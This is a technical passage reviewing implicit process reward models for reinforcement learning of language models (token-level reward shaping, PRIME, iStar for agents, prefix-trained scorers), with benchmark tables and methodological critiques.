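$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}e^{\beta_3 r(x,y)/\beta_2}.$$

With $\beta_3=0$ and $\beta_1=\beta_2$, the extra training would just lead back to the DPO model. The explicit reward model is therefore an important part of the method. Zhong and colleagues include it to stop responses from becoming extremely long or short.

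They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and compared several ways of delivering the reward. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and style-corrected win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of harder chat prompts.

| Training | Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO with an 8B reward model | End token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| Full reward, delayed | End token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
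| Full reward, by sentence | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Full reward, by token | Every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Log-ratios as shaping only | Every token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

For any given response, the three versions with the full reward have the same total, so in theory they have the same optimum. Delivering the reward token by token still raised win rates by 6 to 7 points over delivering it at the end. The version in the last row subtracts the whole implicit reward back out at the end token, so the total is only the explicit model's score. This version did about as well as the full method. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the log-ratios help mainly as shaping, and these two comparisons support that conclusion.

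The size of shaping's improvement over ordinary PPO is less certain, because the PPO run used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and the shaped runs used one with 1 billion. The runs therefore differed in the total reward as well as its timing. Reinforced Token Optimization also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data.

Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for faster learning. Suppose there are $A$ possible tokens, responses are $H$ tokens long, and a strong model gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. A learner given only the score of each complete response may need $A^H$ trials to find the strong model's most probable response. A learner given the strong model's log-probability for every token needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ or $A^H$ trials, whichever is smaller. With ten possible tokens, responses 20 tokens long and $\xi=4$, that is 100,000 trials instead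 of $10^{20}$.

The saving depends on log-probabilities never being positive. Adding tokens to a prefix can't raise its total log-probability, so once a prefix is too improbable, the learner can rule out every response that begins with it. Log-ratios can be positive, so later tokens can make up for a low prefix score, and the learner can't rule out responses this way.

### PRIME and the refreshed scorer

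A frozen scorer falls behind the policy it trains, because the policy moves towards text that the scorer never saw. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, keep the scorer up to date with a method called PRIME. The policy, the scorer and the reference model all start as the same fine-tuned model, so every token score is zero at first. Each round of training then works as follows:

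1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a verifier marks them right or wrong.
2. The program filters the prompts by how often the policy got them right.
3. The scorer trains on the remaining responses with the cross-entropy loss that Yuan and colleagues used for implicit process reward models.
4. The policy trains on the verified outcomes plus the scorer's token log-ratios, used as rewards.

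Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME raised average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the fine-tuned model. Much of that gain would have come from the verifier's outcome rewards alone. PRIME scored 3.7% higher on the test problems than the same algorithm with only outcome rewards in a run of 800 steps, and about 4.4% higher when the policy wrote 16 responses per prompt instead of four. It reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time.

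Cui and colleagues found that refreshing the scorer during training made it better at ranking right responses above wrong ones. A frozen scorer's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the accuracy of refreshed scorers rose. The researchers also trained one scorer beforehand on 500,000 extra examples from other models. Using it led to a much worse policy than using a scorer that started from the fine-tuned model with no scorer training. High accuracy on other models' text was evidently a poor guide to a scorer's usefulness in training.

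Cui and colleagues also compared using the scores as rewards with using the same scores as a baseline. The rewards did much better than the baseline, a conventional value model, or the outcome reward alone, and they conclude that process reward models work better than value models. But the formulas for $A_t$ show that the two uses of the scores differ only by $\hat r$, which is the same for every token in a response. The improvement over the baseline therefore came from an extra reward for the complete response, so the comparison is not evidence that the scores credit the right tokens. A run that added $\hat r$ only at the end token would show whether the token-level detail contributed anything.

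The baseline may have failed because of its scale. Cross-entropy training pushes the scores of confidently judged solutions towards 3 or −3, while the outcome reward is 1 or 0. Near the end of a correct solution with a prefix score of 2.9, for example, $A_t$ is 1 − 2.9 = −1.9. This mismatch does no harm when averaged over many samples, but it adds a lot of noise when there are only a few samples per prompt. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the developer set the scale of the log-ratios through $\beta_1$, which may be why pure shaping worked there.

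Scorers other than PRIME's also work in this role. In *AIRL-S* (2025), a scorer learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning gave better average results than PRIME when both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without best-of-N.

### Agents that act over many turns

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that act in an environment. Its method, iStar, scores whole turns, each consisting of the model's written reasoning and the action it chooses. iStar trains the scorer with the DPO loss on pairs of better and worse episodes from the current policy. A turn's score is the scorer's log-ratio against the latest snapshot of the policy rather than the original model.

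This choice of reference changes what the scores do. The log-ratio against a fixed reference model, minus a KL penalty with the same β, is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the scorer. So although iStar has no explicit KL penalty, its scores contain one. They pull the policy towards the scorer's own probabilities and fade as the two models come to agree.

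iStar runs eight episodes for each prompt. It standardizes the outcome rewards across the episodes, standardizes the turn scores across all turns in those episodes, and adds the two results. Each turn gets credit only for its own score, so iStar treats the log-ratio as an advantage.

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, iStar raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 86.5%, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone and 81.5% for PRIME. In VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it reached 91.7%, compared with 86.3%. These are averages over three runs. The next table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues changed parts of the method, with one run per version.

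| Training signal | WebShop success (%) | WebShop score | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 76.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Outcome plus the game's own step rewards | – | – | 87.5 |
| Step scores merged into the outcome reward | 81.3 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| Token-level scores | 82.0 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 94.7 | 93.0 |

Scoring whole turns beat scoring individual tokens by 7 points in WebShop and 4 in VisualSokoban, which fits the evidence that single-token scores are noisy. The size of the gap is uncertain because the single WebShop run of iStar came out 2.6 points above its three-run average, and results vary by about 3 points between runs.

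Merging the step scores into the outcome reward before computing advantages also did worse than standardizing the two separately. The comparison supports separate standardization, which keeps one signal from dominating the other but gives a scorer that has learned almost nothing as much influence as one that has learned a lot. Liu and colleagues take the result as a reason to "gate" the credit for a step by the success of the task, but iStar adds the two signals without gating either. If six of eight episodes succeed, the outcome part is −1.73 for the two failures. A turn in a failed episode that scores two standard deviations above the mean still gets a total of 0.27, so training makes that turn more likely.

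In VisualSokoban, the success rate rose even though the scorer had no access to the board. The policy receives the board as an image, but its scorer starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reads only text. The scores can therefore reflect a move only through the reasoning the policy wrote about it, and the scorer cannot detect when that reasoning misdescribes the board.

In the third environment, SOTOPIA, two models hold a conversation in which each has a private goal, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the goal was met. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 14% and 48% on hard scenarios, but the ratings rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, increases of only 2% and 7%. The theory is also weakest here. The paper relies on Zhong and colleagues for the proof that the scores form a step-wise reward, and that proof assumes each action has only one possible result, whereas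 a conversation partner can reply in many ways.

### Training every prefix to predict the outcome

PRIME and iStar still fit their scorers to complete responses, and preference or outcome labels for complete responses leave the token scores largely undetermined. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tackles this directly by training the score of every prefix. The prefix score after $t$ tokens, divided by $t$, is

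$$\bar v_\phi(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

For a solution of $T$ tokens with outcome $R$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R\,\log\sigma\big(\bar v_\phi(t)-m\big)+(1-R)\,\log\big[1-\sigma\big(\bar v_\phi(t)+m\big)\big]\Big)\right].$$

The loss pushes the average score above the margin $m$ at every position in a correct solution and below $-m$ at every position in an incorrect one. The experiments use β = 10 and $m$ = 5.

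Each prefix's label records how one continuation from it turned out, so every prefix of a right solution is labelled right, even though some steps may be mistakes that the model later corrected. If the policy reaches the right answer from a prefix 70% of the time, 70% of that prefix's labels will be 1. Without the margin, and with unfiltered samples, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\bar v_\phi(t))$ equals 0.7. The target is therefore the ordinary value of the prefix when the current policy finishes the text. This value rises as the policy improves, so an old scorer goes out of date.

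The trained scores differ from these probabilities, partly because the training data are balanced, with one right and one wrong solution to each problem. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a prefix with a 40% chance of success appears six times as often in the right solutions as in the wrong ones, so its target rises to 86%. The margin stretches the scores further. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* therefore describes them as scores that separate good prefixes from bad ones. Removing the margin, which should bring the scores closer to probabilities, lowered both best-of-N accuracy and the F1 for locating errors by about 2 points on Qwen3-0.6B.

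Log-ratios also cannot fit this target everywhere. Suppose a prefix has a 70% chance of success whichever plausible token comes next. To keep the average score at the matching level of 0.85, each of those tokens must also score 0.85. At β = 10, the scorer would have to make each of them 9% more likely than the reference model does. If the reference model gives them a total probability of 96%, the scorer's total would be 105%, which is impossible.

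### Policy results and the collapse of the scorer

The researchers then trained policies with GRPO, an algorithm that standardizes the outcome rewards across several responses to a prompt, and added advantages computed from the scores. The last column of the table shows the results of also updating every next token that the policy gave a probability of at least 10%, including those it did not choose. Each figure is the average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem.

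| Model | Before | Outcome reward only | With DPO scores | With prefix-trained scores | Plus unchosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

On the two Qwen models, adding the new scores improved results by 2 to 3 points over the outcome reward alone. On the two Llama models the gain was half a point or less, small enough that a second run could easily reverse it. DPO scores helped on two models and hurt on the other two. PRIME, rerun in the study's own setting, led the outcome reward by less than a point on the Qwen models and trailed it on both Llama models, a much weaker result than Cui and colleagues reported.

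The right target changes with the policy, so the scorer needs updating, but updating can also ruin its accuracy. On Llama-3.2-1B, simple updates on the policy's latest responses soon lowered the scorer's accuracy towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen scorer. The study attributes this to unbalanced labels. Nearly every response to an easy prompt is right and nearly every response to a hard one is wrong, so a scorer can reduce its loss by learning how hard the prompt is instead of which response is better.

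Either of two corrections prevented the collapse. The first adds the logit of $\mu$, the policy's success rate on the prompt, to the score inside the loss, which supplies the per-prompt constant that log-ratios lack. The second weights right responses by $1-\mu$ and wrong ones by $\mu$, so that the two groups have equal total weight.

The combination worked best, although it corrects for difficulty twice. For example, a policy might solve a prompt 75% of the time and have the same chance of success after a given prefix. The weights already make right and wrong outcomes equally important, so the best total inside the loss, ignoring the margin, is 0. The added logit is 1.10, so the score must be −1.10. A prefix that leaves the chance of success unchanged therefore gets a negative score on an easy prompt and a positive one on a hard prompt. This does little damage in training, because the program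 compares responses to the same prompt, but it makes the scores less like values.

These corrections account for much of the improvement. With updates to unchosen tokens, training with an ordinary implicit process reward model gave an average of 14.7 on Qwen3-0.6B. The prefix loss raised it to 15.4, and adding both corrections raised it to 16.7. The choice of reference model mattered as much. When the scores for unchosen tokens used the original fine-tuned model as the reference instead of the current policy, the average fell from 16.7 to 15.2. On Llama-3.2-1B it fell from 4.8 to 3.8, below the average with the outcome reward alone. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* attributes the current policy's advantage as a reference to lower variance. Another possible cause is the KL penalty that this choice of reference builds into the scores.

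### Better policies as evidence about the scores

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge step scorers by the policies they help train, since training policies is the scorers' main purpose. This is sensible for a developer who wants only the finished policy. But a good policy is little evidence that the same scores can steer a search well, because in all the methods described here an outcome reward or an explicit reward model also trains the policy. On Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO gained 2.9 points with the outcome reward alone and 4.7 points when prefix-trained scores were added.

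Which scorer trains the better policy may also depend on the algorithm. With plain GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, DPO scores led to a better policy than the implicit process reward model, 14.0 to 13.3. When the algorithm also updated unchosen tokens, the implicit process reward model did better, 14.7 to 14.1. These differences could also be noise, in which case a single training run cannot rank scorers this close together.

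A simple control would be to shuffle the scores among the tokens in each response before training. This would help separate the effect of accurate per-token credit from the effects of the scores' total and spread, the refreshed scorer and the outcome reward, all of which shuffling leaves unchanged. If the policy improved just as much with shuffled scores, the benefit of the original scores would not have depended on their being right about particular tokens.
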